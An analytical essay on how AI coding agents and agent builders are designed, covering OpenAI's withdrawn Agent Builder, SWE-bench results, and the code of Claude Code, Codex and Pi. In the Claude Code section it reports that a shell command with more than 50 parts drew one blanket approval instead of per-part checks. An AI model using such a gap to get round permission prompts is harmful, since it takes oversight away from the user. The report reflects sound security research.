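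OpenAI illustrated the launch with a customer-service workflow. The first node screened the message for attempts to trick the model, the second classified it, and an if/else node sent it to one of three agents, for returns, customer retention or general information. A last check looked for made-up claims in the answer. This is Anthropic's routing pattern with safety checks at both ends. Each agent could use a model to do its part, but the canvas fixed the path between them.

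Two customers praised how quickly they could build with the canvas. Ramp, a financial software company, said it had cut iteration cycles by 70%, kept product, legal and engineering staff "on the same page", and let the company put an agent into use in two sprints instead of two quarters. LY Corporation, a Japanese internet company, said it built its first multi-agent workflow in under two hours. OpenAI selected both statements, and neither covers how well the agents performed once built. AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder*, an entry in an MIT-hosted catalogue of agent products, lists no benchmark results or third-party testing.

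The praise does point to an advantage of graphs that wouldn't show up in a comparison with loops on accuracy alone. A lawyer can see from a diagram that every refund passes through an approval node. The lawyer would learn much less from a system prompt, because instructing the model to get approval doesn't guarantee that it will.

### The withdrawal

OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026, just under eight months after launching Agent Builder, that it was winding the product down. It shut Agent Builder down on 30 November. In the notice, OpenAI offered users the Agents SDK for workflows that should continue as code, and Workspace Agents in ChatGPT for "use cases better suited to natural language prompting".

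The two routes affect a workflow very differently. OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder* told users to open the workflow, choose the code view and copy the code in Python or TypeScript. A developer who runs that code with the SDK can keep the branches and loses only the canvas. A user who chooses a Workspace Agent pastes the same code into a chat and asks ChatGPT to turn it into an agent. This route can amount to a control transfer, and OpenAI warned that workflows "with strong determinism at their core may not migrate faithfully". It advised users to run representative inputs through the new agent and compare its behavior with what they had expected from the old workflow. The warning is useful evidence that an agent with instructions isn't always an adequate substitute for a graph, because it comes from a company that sells agents.

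Customers objected on the company's developer forum, in the thread *Deprecation notice* (2026). One developer had built chat assistants for several clients the way OpenAI recommended, with ChatKit on each client's site and Agent Builder running everything behind it. OpenAI kept ChatKit but withdrew Agent Builder, and the developer said that running a server for each client instead would make the work uneconomic. Another participant replied that one server could handle all the clients if their instructions and tools were stored as data.

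The practical problem was hosting. The first developer moved to a cheap IBM server that took almost 20 seconds to start when a visitor arrived, and keeping it running would cost $15 to $30 a month. Another got the startup time down to about three seconds on Amazon's Lambda service, but wrote, "Agent Builder was much easier. I am already missing it." Others asked OpenAI to release the product as open source. These are a few people in one thread, and they were there because they had a problem, but their complaints are about the product's short life and the cost of replacing a hosted service. Nobody in the thread reports that a model loop worked better than the workflow.

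### Why OpenAI ended it

OpenAI gave no reason in its notice. Outsiders have offered explanations, but most are guesses. One forum participant said the end was "clearly coming" because OpenAI had offered little support after the launch. MintMCP, which sells tools for governing agents, cites the shutdown as an example of the danger of depending on one platform. Pickaxe, which sells an agent-building platform, notes that OpenAI announced no better visual builder to replace it.

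OpenAI may have withdrawn the workflow builder because it no longer wanted to maintain it, rather than because it had learned that loops beat workflows. Pickaxe also points out that OpenAI announced the end of two other products on the same day, its Evals platform for testing models and its reusable prompts. Neither has much to do with the choice between graphs and loops. OpenAI's later products do favor loops, but the company also continued to support fixed workflows in code. OpenAI Academy's *Builder Bootcamp* (2026) taught routing, handoffs and guardrails in August, with a customer-support agent as the example.

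Visual builders in general did not disappear. In *Tested*, Ganglani (2026) ran the same agent on Agent Builder and on n8n, an automation tool with a similar canvas, two days before Agent Builder's shutdown. n8n was still receiving daily updates.

Since the shutdown, OpenAI has rewritten its migration instructions for people who can no longer access their workflows. Anyone who didn't save the code in time has to rebuild the workflow from notes or tests, recording what each branch did and what should happen if a tool fails or a user declines an action. The instructions still offer no replacement canvas.

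### The newer guidance

Anthropic's 2024 guide, which it still hosts with updated model names, advised developers to try an agent only after simpler designs had failed. In March 2026, Anthropic advised them in *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) to try a single agent first, with the steps written into its prompt, and to split the task into a workflow only if the agent couldn't handle it reliably.

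The list of patterns is also shorter. It keeps chaining (now called sequential), parallel and evaluator-optimizer workflows, which Anthropic says cover the vast majority of production cases, but no longer lists routing and orchestrator-workers separately. Those were the two patterns in which the model chose a branch or invented the subtasks, so a capable agent may have made them less necessary, though Anthropic doesn't give that as the reason. Anthropic again cites work with "dozens of teams" as its evidence.

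A month later, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) went further and urged developers to keep asking what their harness could stop doing. It argues that code around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date. Anthropic had found such outdated assumptions in its own long-running agent. On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, the model Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% when every tool result went into its context and 61.6% when it could write code to filter the results first. Both scores come from the same model, which makes this better evidence than a customer's before-and-after account. But the change was in how the agent handled tool output, and the old design was not a fixed workflow, so the result supports using more general tools but provides little evidence about control transfer.

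Other figures in the same article show how much the model matters. With the same compaction setup on BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room Anthropic gave it, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. A team that rewrote its harness between those releases could easily have credited the rewrite for gains that came from the model.

Anthropic recommends keeping dedicated tools for actions that are hard to reverse. If an agent does all its work through a general command line, the harness receives only a string of text for every action, whether the agent is listing files or sending money. A dedicated tool such as the shop's `issue_refund` gives the harness a named action with an order number and an amount, which it can block, log or show to a manager.

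Changing the tools in the middle of a run, as Octomind had wanted to do, also costs money. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has recently processed and stored, but adding or removing a tool invalidates the stored copy. A shop that gives the model its payment tool only after the policy check may then pay full price for the whole history. Anthropic suggests using a search tool that adds new tool definitions at the end of the history instead.

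OpenAI has moved from explaining the loop to running it. In April, OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) criticized frameworks that work with any company's models for not making full use of the best models, and offered a harness built for OpenAI's models. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a service that runs the harness from Codex, its coding agent, on OpenAI's systems. Developers supply a task, a model, tools and a place to run code, and OpenAI handles the loop, the compaction and any subagents. OpenAI charges only for tokens and tools, so it earns more when agents use more of them.

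OpenAI now sorts its products largely by who runs the loop. OpenAI runs it for users of the Agents API, the Agents SDK runs it inside the developer's application, and developers can write it themselves with the Responses API. Writing the loop themselves is closest to what Anthropic recommended in 2024, and OpenAI rates it as the most work. The Agents API is the least work but makes developers depend on OpenAI's service, as Agent Builder did. On 4 December 2026, four days after Agent Builder shut down, OpenAI's *Elevated error rates in the Agents API* (2026) reported degraded performance. The Codex harness is open source, though, so developers can read its code even while OpenAI runs it.

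The two companies' latest examples support different conclusions about subagents. Ciridae, an OpenAI customer, says that the Agents API raised its evaluation score from 0.71 to 0.85 and made its system four times faster, and credits subagents with much of the improvement. In October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advised developers to fold subagents back into the main loop and let one agent load instructions and tools as it needs them. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found companies whose agents mirrored their organization charts, with separate agents for invoices, shipping and returns. Details got lost at every handoff, and nobody measured the whole system because each team tested its own part. One unnamed customer roughly doubled its speed by going back to a single agent.

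Both accounts can be true, because subagents save time when the parts of a job are independent and can run at once, but waste it when each part depends on the results of the one before. Anthropic uses them on a very large scale where the work divides well. Anthropic's *Articles* lists a November piece about a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

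## SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent: one team's elaborate and minimal coding agents

A group of researchers from Princeton and Stanford published an elaborate coding agent, SWE-agent, in 2024 and a tiny one, mini-SWE-agent, in 2025. Both are open source, and the group also maintains the public benchmark on which people usually test such agents. This makes their evidence easier to check than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, most of which isn't open to outsiders.

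### How SWE-bench scores an agent

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 2,294 tasks drawn from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects. The team selected accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept only the cases in which the fix made at least one failing test pass.

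In each task, the agent gets the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch. The codebases average 438,000 lines. In one issue, Django, a framework for building websites, queried its database at login even when there was no username to look up. The two-line human fix made the login function stop early if the username or password was missing. A scoring program applies the agent's patch and runs tests that the agent never sees, including those that the human fix turned from failing to passing and those that passed both before and after it. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

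In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked some files, and the model had to write the patch in one go rather than work in a loop.

Some of the tasks were unfair, for example because the tests checked for details that the issue never mentioned. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Researchers also use SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 mostly self-contained bug fixes that costs less to run.

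### SWE-agent's special commands

SWE-agent was a model loop from the start, with a thought before each command as in ReAct. What Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, added was a set of commands designed for models. They had noticed that GPT-4 Turbo struggled with the ordinary Linux command line, or shell. A text search could return pages of irrelevant lines, and an edit printed nothing to show whether it had worked. So they gave the model these aids:

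- Three search commands return at most 50 results. If there are more, the model gets none of them and a suggestion to search for something more specific.
- A file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time, and the model can scroll or jump to a line.
- An `edit` command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. A linter, which checks code for mistakes such as bad indentation, runs on every edit, and SWE-agent discards edits that fail the check.
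- The program shrinks all but the last five command outputs to a single line each, to save room in the context window.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of Lite (54 tasks), while a loop with only the shell solved 11.0% (33 tasks). The paper's introduction reports a larger advantage of 10.7 points, but that figure compares SWE-agent, whose prompt included a worked example, with a shell agent whose prompt had none.

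The team also removed or changed one part at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Solved on Lite |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| `edit` without the linter | 15.0% |
| Full history kept | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% |

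With 300 tasks, a three-point difference is nine tasks and could well be chance. The loss from removing `edit` is harder to dismiss as chance, and it fits the model's behavior on the full benchmark, where just over half of the runs had at least one failed edit. After one failure, the probability that the model would eventually get the edit right fell from 90.5% to 57.2%.

A badly chosen tool could hurt an agent even in 2024, when good ones clearly helped. Agents with a search tool that showed one match at a time, much like the one in a text editor, did worse than agents with no search commands. The model tended to go through the matches one by one until it had seen them all, which used up its budget.

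The comparison with the plain shell probably overstates SWE-agent's advantage somewhat, because Yang and colleagues refined SWE-agent's commands by watching the model fail on practice tasks and trying different settings, but adapted the shell agent from an earlier project.

### Agentless beats the loops of 2024

Two months after the SWE-agent paper, a group at the University of Illinois asked whether a coding agent needed to choose its own steps at all. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, replaced the loop with workflow code that runs the same three stages for every issue:

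1. **Locate.** The model sees the list of files and names the suspicious ones, and a separate similarity search suggests more. The model then sees only the names of the classes and functions in the top three files, picks the relevant ones, and finally narrows these down to particular places to edit. The program samples this last answer four times.
2. **Repair.** For each of the four sets of locations, the model writes ten patches, which makes 40 per issue.
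3. **Validate.** The model writes tests that try to reproduce the bug. The program runs these and the project's existing tests on the patches, discards the worse ones and submits the patch that occurs most often among the rest.

The model does a lot of work here, but it never decides what happens next. The results were embarrassing for loops:

| System | Model | Lite | Verified | Average cost per Lite task |
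|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.3% | 23.2% | $2.53 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.6% | $1.62 |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | 38.8% | $0.70 |

Agentless beat every open-source agent on Lite, though several closed commercial systems scored higher, up to 43%. OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and then o1.

This is evidence against control transfer with the models of 2024, but it isn't a clean test, because Agentless chose among 40 patches while SWE-agent submitted the one it ended up with. A team could also run a loop many times and pick the best patch. The method of choosing mattered. When Xia and colleagues picked the most common patch without running any tests, Agentless solved 77 tasks instead of 96. But with only four patches per issue it still solved 80, compared with 55 for SWE-agent using the same model, so the fixed sequence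 probably explains some of the difference.

It did worse than the closed-source agents on issues that gave no hint of where the bug was. Xia and colleagues attributed this to the agents' more complex search tools.

They said they distrusted loops because models misused tools, chose next steps poorly, and couldn't tell when they had gone wrong. All three complaints are about the models of the time, so better models could make these complaints obsolete.

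### A hundred lines and a shell

In July 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent. On its introductory page, *mini-swe-agent*, the team asks what would happen if SWE-agent were a hundred times smaller and still worked "nearly as well". They explain that in 2024 they had focused heavily on tools and special interfaces, but more capable models had since made much of this unnecessary.

The core of the program amounts to this:

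```
messages = [instructions, issue]
until the model submits or reaches a limit:
    reply   = call_model(messages)
    command = find_bash_command(reply)
    output  = subprocess.run(command)
    append reply and output to messages
```

The model's only tool is bash, the standard Linux shell. In version 1, the model wrote a command in its reply and the program extracted it from the text, so the agent worked even with models that didn't support tool calls. Version 2 uses tool calls.

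mini-SWE-agent runs each command in a new shell using `subprocess.run`, Python's usual way of starting another program. Changes to files persist between commands, but changes to the shell's state, such as the current folder, do not. If the model runs `cd tests` to move to another folder, the next command still starts in the original one, so the model has to write `cd tests && pytest` to run the tests there. This adds a little work for the model but is much more convenient for the developer, who doesn't have to keep a shell running. To run the agent inside a container, which is an isolated environment, the developer replaces `subprocess.run` with `docker exec`.

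The history is linear, meaning the program only adds to it. The log of a run is therefore exactly what the model saw, which helps with debugging and with training models on past runs. However, the history also keeps growing as the run goes on.

Comparing the two agents part by part shows what the team gave up:

| Job | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find code | Search commands with a limit on results | `grep` and `find` |
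| Read a file | Viewer with 100 numbered lines | `cat` or `sed` |
| Change a file | `edit`, with the new lines displayed | `sed`, or a short script |
| Catch a bad edit | Automatic linter | The model has to check |
| Save context | Shrinks older outputs | Keeps the whole history |

The hundred lines of mini-SWE-agent cover the agent itself. The connections to the model and the shell, plus a script to start the agent, take about a hundred more. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole package at about 9,000 lines of Python. The package also includes two user interfaces, a program for running many tasks at once and a viewer for past runs.

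Nothing in the loop is specific to fixing bugs. *Software Engineering Agents for Embodied Controller Generation* (2025) reports using it with a different prompt to write programs that steer a character through small grid worlds.

### From 65% to 97%

The team announced mini-SWE-agent with a score of 65% on Verified and later advertised more than 74% with a different model and nearly the same agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists 64.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 74.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026, the top score on the team's own leaderboard was 76.8%, with Claude Opus 4.5. By September, the top score was 97.0%, with Claude Opus 5, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Vals AI also recorded 96.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro at about ten cents a task.

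Small differences between such scores mean little, because Vals AI got 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro with the same agent, two points above the survey's figure.

The highest scores are also weaker evidence of coding ability than they seem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), which made those tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description given. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82.

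One likely reason is contamination, since the projects are public and models may have seen the answers during training. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the human fixes from memory. In one task the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't clearly specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a later version had added it. Newer models may also be better at guessing what hidden tests require, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

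OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Vals AI has since archived its own leaderboard because the top models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. Researchers still use Verified for other purposes. In November 2026, for example, *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* used it with mini-SWE-agent, limited to 250 steps, to study how to make coding agents cheaper.

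### Separating the model from the tools

The model chose the next step in both SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. The team made the second agent simpler by cutting tools and removing the code that managed the context. People sometimes cite mini-SWE-agent as proof that agents should drop their workflows and let the model take charge, but SWE-agent didn't have a workflow. Agentless, which came from a different group, did have one.

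Scores rose mostly because the models improved. The shell agent in the 2024 paper was much like mini-SWE-agent, and it solved 11.0% of Lite with GPT-4 Turbo. Verified is a little easier than Lite, but the difference is far too small to explain a jump to 65%, since SWE-agent with GPT-4 solved 18.0% of Lite and 22.4% of Verified. The model also makes a large difference when the agent and tasks stay the same. When Vals AI tested models in mini-SWE-agent on Verified, the weakest it lists, Command A, solved 7.8%.

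It's harder to say how much the special commands help now, because that requires running both agents on the same model. The survey appears to show large gaps between the two agents on the same models, but its label for SWE-agent is doubtful. With Claude Sonnet 4, it lists 72.4% for "SWE-agent + tools" and 64.9% for mini-SWE-agent, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lists 63.2% and 52.8%. The survey may have combined the names of two systems, since the SWE-bench results that Xia and colleagues collected in 2024 already included a closed-source system called "Tools", separate from SWE-agent. The runs also used different settings.

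Comparing whole agents, even under matched conditions, might not settle the question. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared command-line agents this way and found that performance depended on the benchmark and that such comparisons are limited in showing which component produced a result. A clean answer would require repeating the 2024 experiment with a current model, removing one part at a time.

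The special commands may help current models, but mini-SWE-agent's results show that these models can score well without them. The team still recommends SWE-agent to people who need particular tools or want to experiment with how an agent handles its history.

### A yardstick for models

SWE-bench's maintainers mainly wanted to compare models, which gave them a reason to prefer the smaller agent even if it scored slightly lower. Their original leaderboard accepted any system, from plain loops to ones that made many attempts and reviewed them, so a high score could come from a good model or from clever engineering around a weaker one. They therefore added a "Bash Only" leaderboard, now the default view for Verified, which runs every model in mini-SWE-agent. According to SWE-bench's page on Verified, they don't tune the agent to raise scores and make only general fixes and clarifications to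 the prompt. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) also chose mini-SWE-agent over SWE-agent for *CodeClash*, a benchmark in which models improve programs that then compete at games such as poker. Their reason was that harnesses with many tools are often optimized for particular models and benchmarks.

This also makes it easy to compare prices. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the team found it about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 and considerably cheaper. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored only about five points lower, and SWE-bench (2025) reports that repeating the GPT-5-mini run costs $18.

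*ProgramBench* (2026), a later benchmark from the same team, goes too far in arguing that this design lets researchers attribute differences in scores directly to the models because there are no handmade tools or prompts to favor one over another. A bash-only test favors models that are good at bash, and some developers now train their models on this agent. Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, trained a coding model on runs from six harnesses, including SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) notes that skill learned in one harness carried over poorly to others. A model trained with mini-SWE-agent could therefore have an advantage on the leaderboard that it wouldn't have elsewhere.

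Even small changes to the agent can affect a model's score. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) lists GPT-5 mini at 62.4% with version 1.7 of mini-SWE-agent and 56.4% with version 2.0. Some of the difference may be chance, but the maintainers warn against comparing results across the two major versions.

A company that sells a coding agent, by contrast, can tune its tools and prompts to one model, even if a competitor's model would do badly with them. Vals AI uses mini-SWE-agent for fairness, though it acknowledges that better harnesses may be possible for a given model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) runs most Claude and GPT models in their developers' own agents and most other models in mini-SWE-agent, and reports each score for a particular combination of model, harness and effort setting.

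## Claude Code, Codex and Pi: how much code surrounds the loop

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a simple loop, and advocates of such loops often cite it as proof that a loop is enough for a serious product. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Claude Code and the great majority of popular coding agents share the core loop design of OpenAI's Codex. But Claude Code had about half a million lines of code in March 2026, and Codex had about 1.1 million in July. Pi is a useful comparison because its developer, Mario Zechner, built only what he needed.

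### What Claude Code's developers say

Claude Code started as a quick terminal program because its creator, Boris Cherny, didn't want to build a user interface. In *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, Cherny recalls giving Sonnet 3.5 a tool for running bash commands and asking it what music was playing. The model wrote a script that looked up the answer in the Mac's music player. Surprised, Cherny concluded that "the model just wants to use tools".

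Cherny advises developers to build for the model of six months from now, according to Traces' *Creator of Claude Code*, a summary of a podcast interview. The reason, also given in Anthropic's harness guidance, is that code written to compensate for a model's weaknesses goes out of date.

It's hard to predict which features fall into that category. In February 2026 the newsletter Product Tapas reported Cherny's prediction that plan mode, in which the model proposes a plan and waits for the user's approval, probably had about a month left. Six weeks later it was still in the code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), which compares the source code of eleven harnesses, found that by July the agents from OpenAI, Google and Mistral had planning modes too. Users may want to approve a plan however good the model is.

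The developers' best-known deletion is the local vector database in an early version of Claude Code, which stored pieces of code as lists of numbers so that a program could find passages similar in meaning to a request. In the current version, the model does the searching. It uses `glob` to find files by name and `grep` to find text inside them, then reads whatever looks relevant. Retrieval systems like the old one usually run their search before the model starts work, so the change probably also moved control of the search from the surrounding code to the model.

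The interview notes *Boris Cherny, Creator of Claude Code* report that the model's own searches "outperformed everything" else the team tried. The team's code index drifted out of date as the code changed, and deciding who could read it raised privacy and security problems. *Agentic search beats RAG for live codebases*, a note on a post by Cherny, adds that an index needs constant rebuilding. These are arguments against an index rather than measurements, and they would still apply if the index had found the right code slightly more often.

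None of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined finds code with this kind of index, which supports Cherny's conclusion. But the teams copy one another, so these aren't eleven independent decisions. Codex, for example, can import Claude Code's sessions and settings. Models can also miss code when they search for it themselves. Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, found that they overlooked code they needed for a new feature or a bug fix. He suspects that training has taught them to read only parts of files.

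### What the leaked code contains

Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source on 31 March 2026, so outsiders could check how simple the tool is. *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (Axios, 2026) reports that a routine update included an internal debugging file that exposed the code. Anthropic confirmed the leak to *Fortune*, where Nolan (2026) reported that it contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files.

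In *Dive into Claude Code*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code has an ordinary model loop at its core, with two extra steps. It shortens the history if necessary before calling the model, and checks each tool call against the permission rules before running it.

This loop is a tiny part of the program. *Claude Code Under the Covers* (2026) counts 1,729 lines in the file that contains it, about 0.3% of the program's roughly 513,000. The loop itself is even smaller, because that file also handles some compaction and recovery. GraphScope's *Dissecting Claude Code* (2026) reports more than 5,000 lines in `REPL.tsx`, one of the main files of the interactive program.

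A different and more widely repeated figure is that 1.6% of the code is "AI decision logic" and 98.4% is everything else. This is a community estimate that Liu and colleagues cite, and it depends on what counts as decision logic, but *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) presents it as the finding of an independent research study.

The largest directories give a rough idea of where the rest of the code goes:

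| Directory | Files | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| `utils` | 564 | Permissions, analysis of shell commands, sandbox, choice of model, usage tracking |
| `components` | 389 | Terminal interface |
| `commands` | 207 | Commands that users type, such as `/compact` |
| `tools` | 184 | The model's tools |
| `services` | 130 | Connections to the model and to outside tools, analytics |

File counts don't show exactly how much code handles permissions or context, because files vary in length and `utils` contains code for several jobs. The interface's share is easier to estimate. *Claude Code Source Code Analysis* finds 132,667 lines, or 25.9% of the total, in the type of file that normally holds interface components. A few of those files contain tools instead, but the interface still takes up far more code than the loop.

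Claude Code's permission system is elaborate partly because asking the user doesn't work very well. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of permission requests. The system therefore also has rules in which a ban always overrides a permission, a classifier that checks whether an action is safe, and an optional sandbox for shell commands. These layers can fail together. Security researchers found that a command with more than 50 parts triggered one general approval request instead of a check on each part, because checking every part had frozen the interface.

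Context handling has five stages, and those that need less computation run first. The program replaces oversized tool results with references, trims old history, applies finer-grained compression to what remains, and substitutes a condensed view for long stretches of the conversation. It asks the model for a full summary only if these steps haven't freed enough room. The recovery code handles cases that would stop a simple loop. For example, the program can retry up to three times when a reply hits the length limit and switch to another model when the first one fails.

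Almost none of this code sets the order of the work, but it can override the model's output. Users can attach scripts called hooks to events. A hook can block a tool call, change its arguments, or make the agent continue after the model ends its turn.

Counts of Claude Code's tools vary. In Chroma's *Lance Martin on the Current State of Agents*, Martin says it has about a dozen. Barbaste and colleagues count 43, and Liu and colleagues count up to 54. Only 19 of the 54 are always included, and for some of the others the model gets only a name until it looks up the details. Claude Code also has a simple mode with three tools, for running commands, reading files and editing them.

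Claude Code has not stayed small under Cherny's policy of deleting code, because it has continued to gain features. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes an agent that can schedule its own future work and delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in one run. The policy is compatible with this growth if the team deletes code that compensates for weak models while adding code for other features customers want.

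### OpenAI's account of Codex

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by a Codex engineer, describes a standard model loop in which one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. In its example, the model has a shell tool, a tool for updating its plan, web search and a weather tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

Much of the article describes the text Codex puts before the user's request, including instructions specific to the model, tool definitions, the project's own instruction files and the current folder. One message lists the folders the model may write to and specifies when it should ask before running a command. A sandbox helps enforce these rules, but only for Codex's own shell tool, so MCP tools have to supply their own protection.

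Because the loop resends its history, the total data sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Codex therefore relies on caching, which works only if the text starts exactly as it did last time. When a user changes permissions partway through, Codex adds a new message instead of editing the old one. An early version listed MCP tools in an inconsistent order, which broke caching. A ten-line loop can work without these precautions, but long runs will cost more.

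Users of early versions of Codex had to type `/compact` to have the model summarize a long history. Codex now calls an OpenAI service automatically once the history passes a set limit. The service returns a shorter list of messages, with an encrypted item that preserves some of the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. This keeps code off the user's computer, but users can't read everything the agent carries forward.

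Bolin's loop accounts for little of Codex's 1.1 million lines of code. Barbaste and colleagues found six-figure line counts for connections to other programs, plugins and a live voice feature. Codex also has rules for shell commands, and a separate model session can review actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Its sandbox works on Linux, macOS and Windows, and Barbaste and colleagues count it among the features that take the most code in any of the harnesses.

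None of the eleven harnesses imports a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain or LangGraph, and Google's agent doesn't use either of Google's own frameworks. This is good evidence that a large coding agent doesn't need such a framework, but weaker evidence that a small team can do without one, since OpenAI and Anthropic can easily write and maintain their own replacements.

### Pi leaves most of it out

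Zechner had liked Claude Code when it was simpler. By late 2025 he thought it had become a "spaceship", and he had no use for 80% of its functions. Its prompt and tools also changed with every release. He wanted to control exactly what the model saw, so he wrote his own agent.

Pi gives the model four tools by default: `read`, `write`, `edit` and `bash`. The system prompt consists of a role, a list of the tools, a few lines of advice (such as reading a file before editing it) and the location of Pi's documentation. The prompt and tool definitions together come to less than 1,000 tokens. Zechner argues that today's models have had so much training on coding tasks that they don't need a 10,000-token system prompt to explain what a coding agent is.

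He gives reasons for what he left out:

- **Permission checks.** An agent that can read private data, run code and use the network can leak that data whatever the checks do, so Zechner calls most of them "security theater". He tells worried users to run Pi in a container.
- **MCP.** Its tool definitions fill the context window. One popular server for controlling a browser adds 21 tools and 13,700 tokens to every session. Zechner prefers small command-line programs with instructions that the model reads when it needs them.
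- **Sub-agents.** Users can't see what a sub-agent does. The model can still start another copy of Pi through `bash`.
- **To-do lists and plan mode.** The model can keep a list or a plan in an ordinary file, where the user can read and change it.
- **A step limit.** Zechner never found a use for one.

The argument against permission checks goes too far. A sandbox may not stop every leak, but it can stop an agent from deleting files outside the project. Sending users to a container also implies that somebody has to provide isolation, even if Pi doesn't.

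Zechner tested Pi with Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a terminal, making five attempts per task. He submitted the results to the public leaderboard and cited Pi's ranking as evidence that a minimal agent can compete with Codex, Cursor and other elaborate harnesses. He also pointed to the benchmark team's own agent, Terminus 2, which was competitive using only a terminal session. But the rival agents ran with their own preferred models, so the ranking doesn't show how much of Pi's result was due to Pi and how much to Opus 4.5.

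Pi has grown as well. It had no compaction in November 2025, and Zechner hadn't missed it. By July 2026 it had compaction and support for 35 model providers, and Barbaste and colleagues place it among harnesses of roughly 80,000 to 110,000 lines. The loop takes up about 790 lines, or around 1%. A loop can therefore be a tiny share of even a deliberately minimal agent, so a small share isn't by itself a sign of bloat.

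Some of those 790 lines handle edge cases, such as a reply that gets cut off at the length limit. Pi doesn't run any of the tool calls in that reply, because an incomplete command can look valid.

Many features that Zechner kept out of the core are available as extensions. Pi comes with 78 example extensions, including a permission check of about 80 lines and a sub-agent tool of about 1,000. Installing enough of them makes Pi more like the agents Zechner was trying to get away from.

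### The three agents compared

The figures for Claude Code come mostly from the code that leaked in March 2026, and those for Codex and Pi mostly from July versions. The compaction thresholds for Claude Code and Codex come from *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which covers slightly earlier releases.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of loop | At most 1,729 lines | Several Rust modules | About 790 lines |
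| Whole program | About 513,000 lines | About 1.1 million lines | Roughly 80,000 to 110,000 lines |
| Tools | 19 always included, up to 54 | 25 to 30 by default | 4 by default, 7 in total |
| System prompt | A dozen or more sections, some rebuilt as the session changes | A separate one for each model, supplied by OpenAI's server | 30 to 40 lines |
| Compaction | Full summary at about 80% of the context window, after lighter steps | At about 90%, through an OpenAI service | Summary when about 16,000 tokens remain |
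| Permissions | Rules, classifier, questions to the user, optional sandbox | Rules, reviewing model, questions to the user, sandbox | No check on tool calls; a trust check on a project's extensions |
| Sub-agents | Yes, and they can start their own | Yes, including one for each row of a data file | Only through `bash` or an extension |

In ordinary use, the model chooses the order of the work in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Claude Code, the standard example of a model loop, also has an optional mode for jobs that involve several agents. In that mode, a lead agent takes its workers through research, synthesis, implementation and verification, which is close to a fixed workflow.

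### Why line counts mislead

Counts of the same program can differ widely. For the leaked version of Claude Code, *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) gives 163,318 lines instead of about 513,000, while NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering* (2026) refers to 64,464 lines of "core" code. Barbaste and colleagues warn that their own counts indicate only orders of magnitude.

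A more serious problem is that developers can move instructions out of the code without removing them from the agent. If the refund shop moves its date check from the code of `issue_refund` into the tool's description, the program gets a few lines shorter but the policy stays the same.

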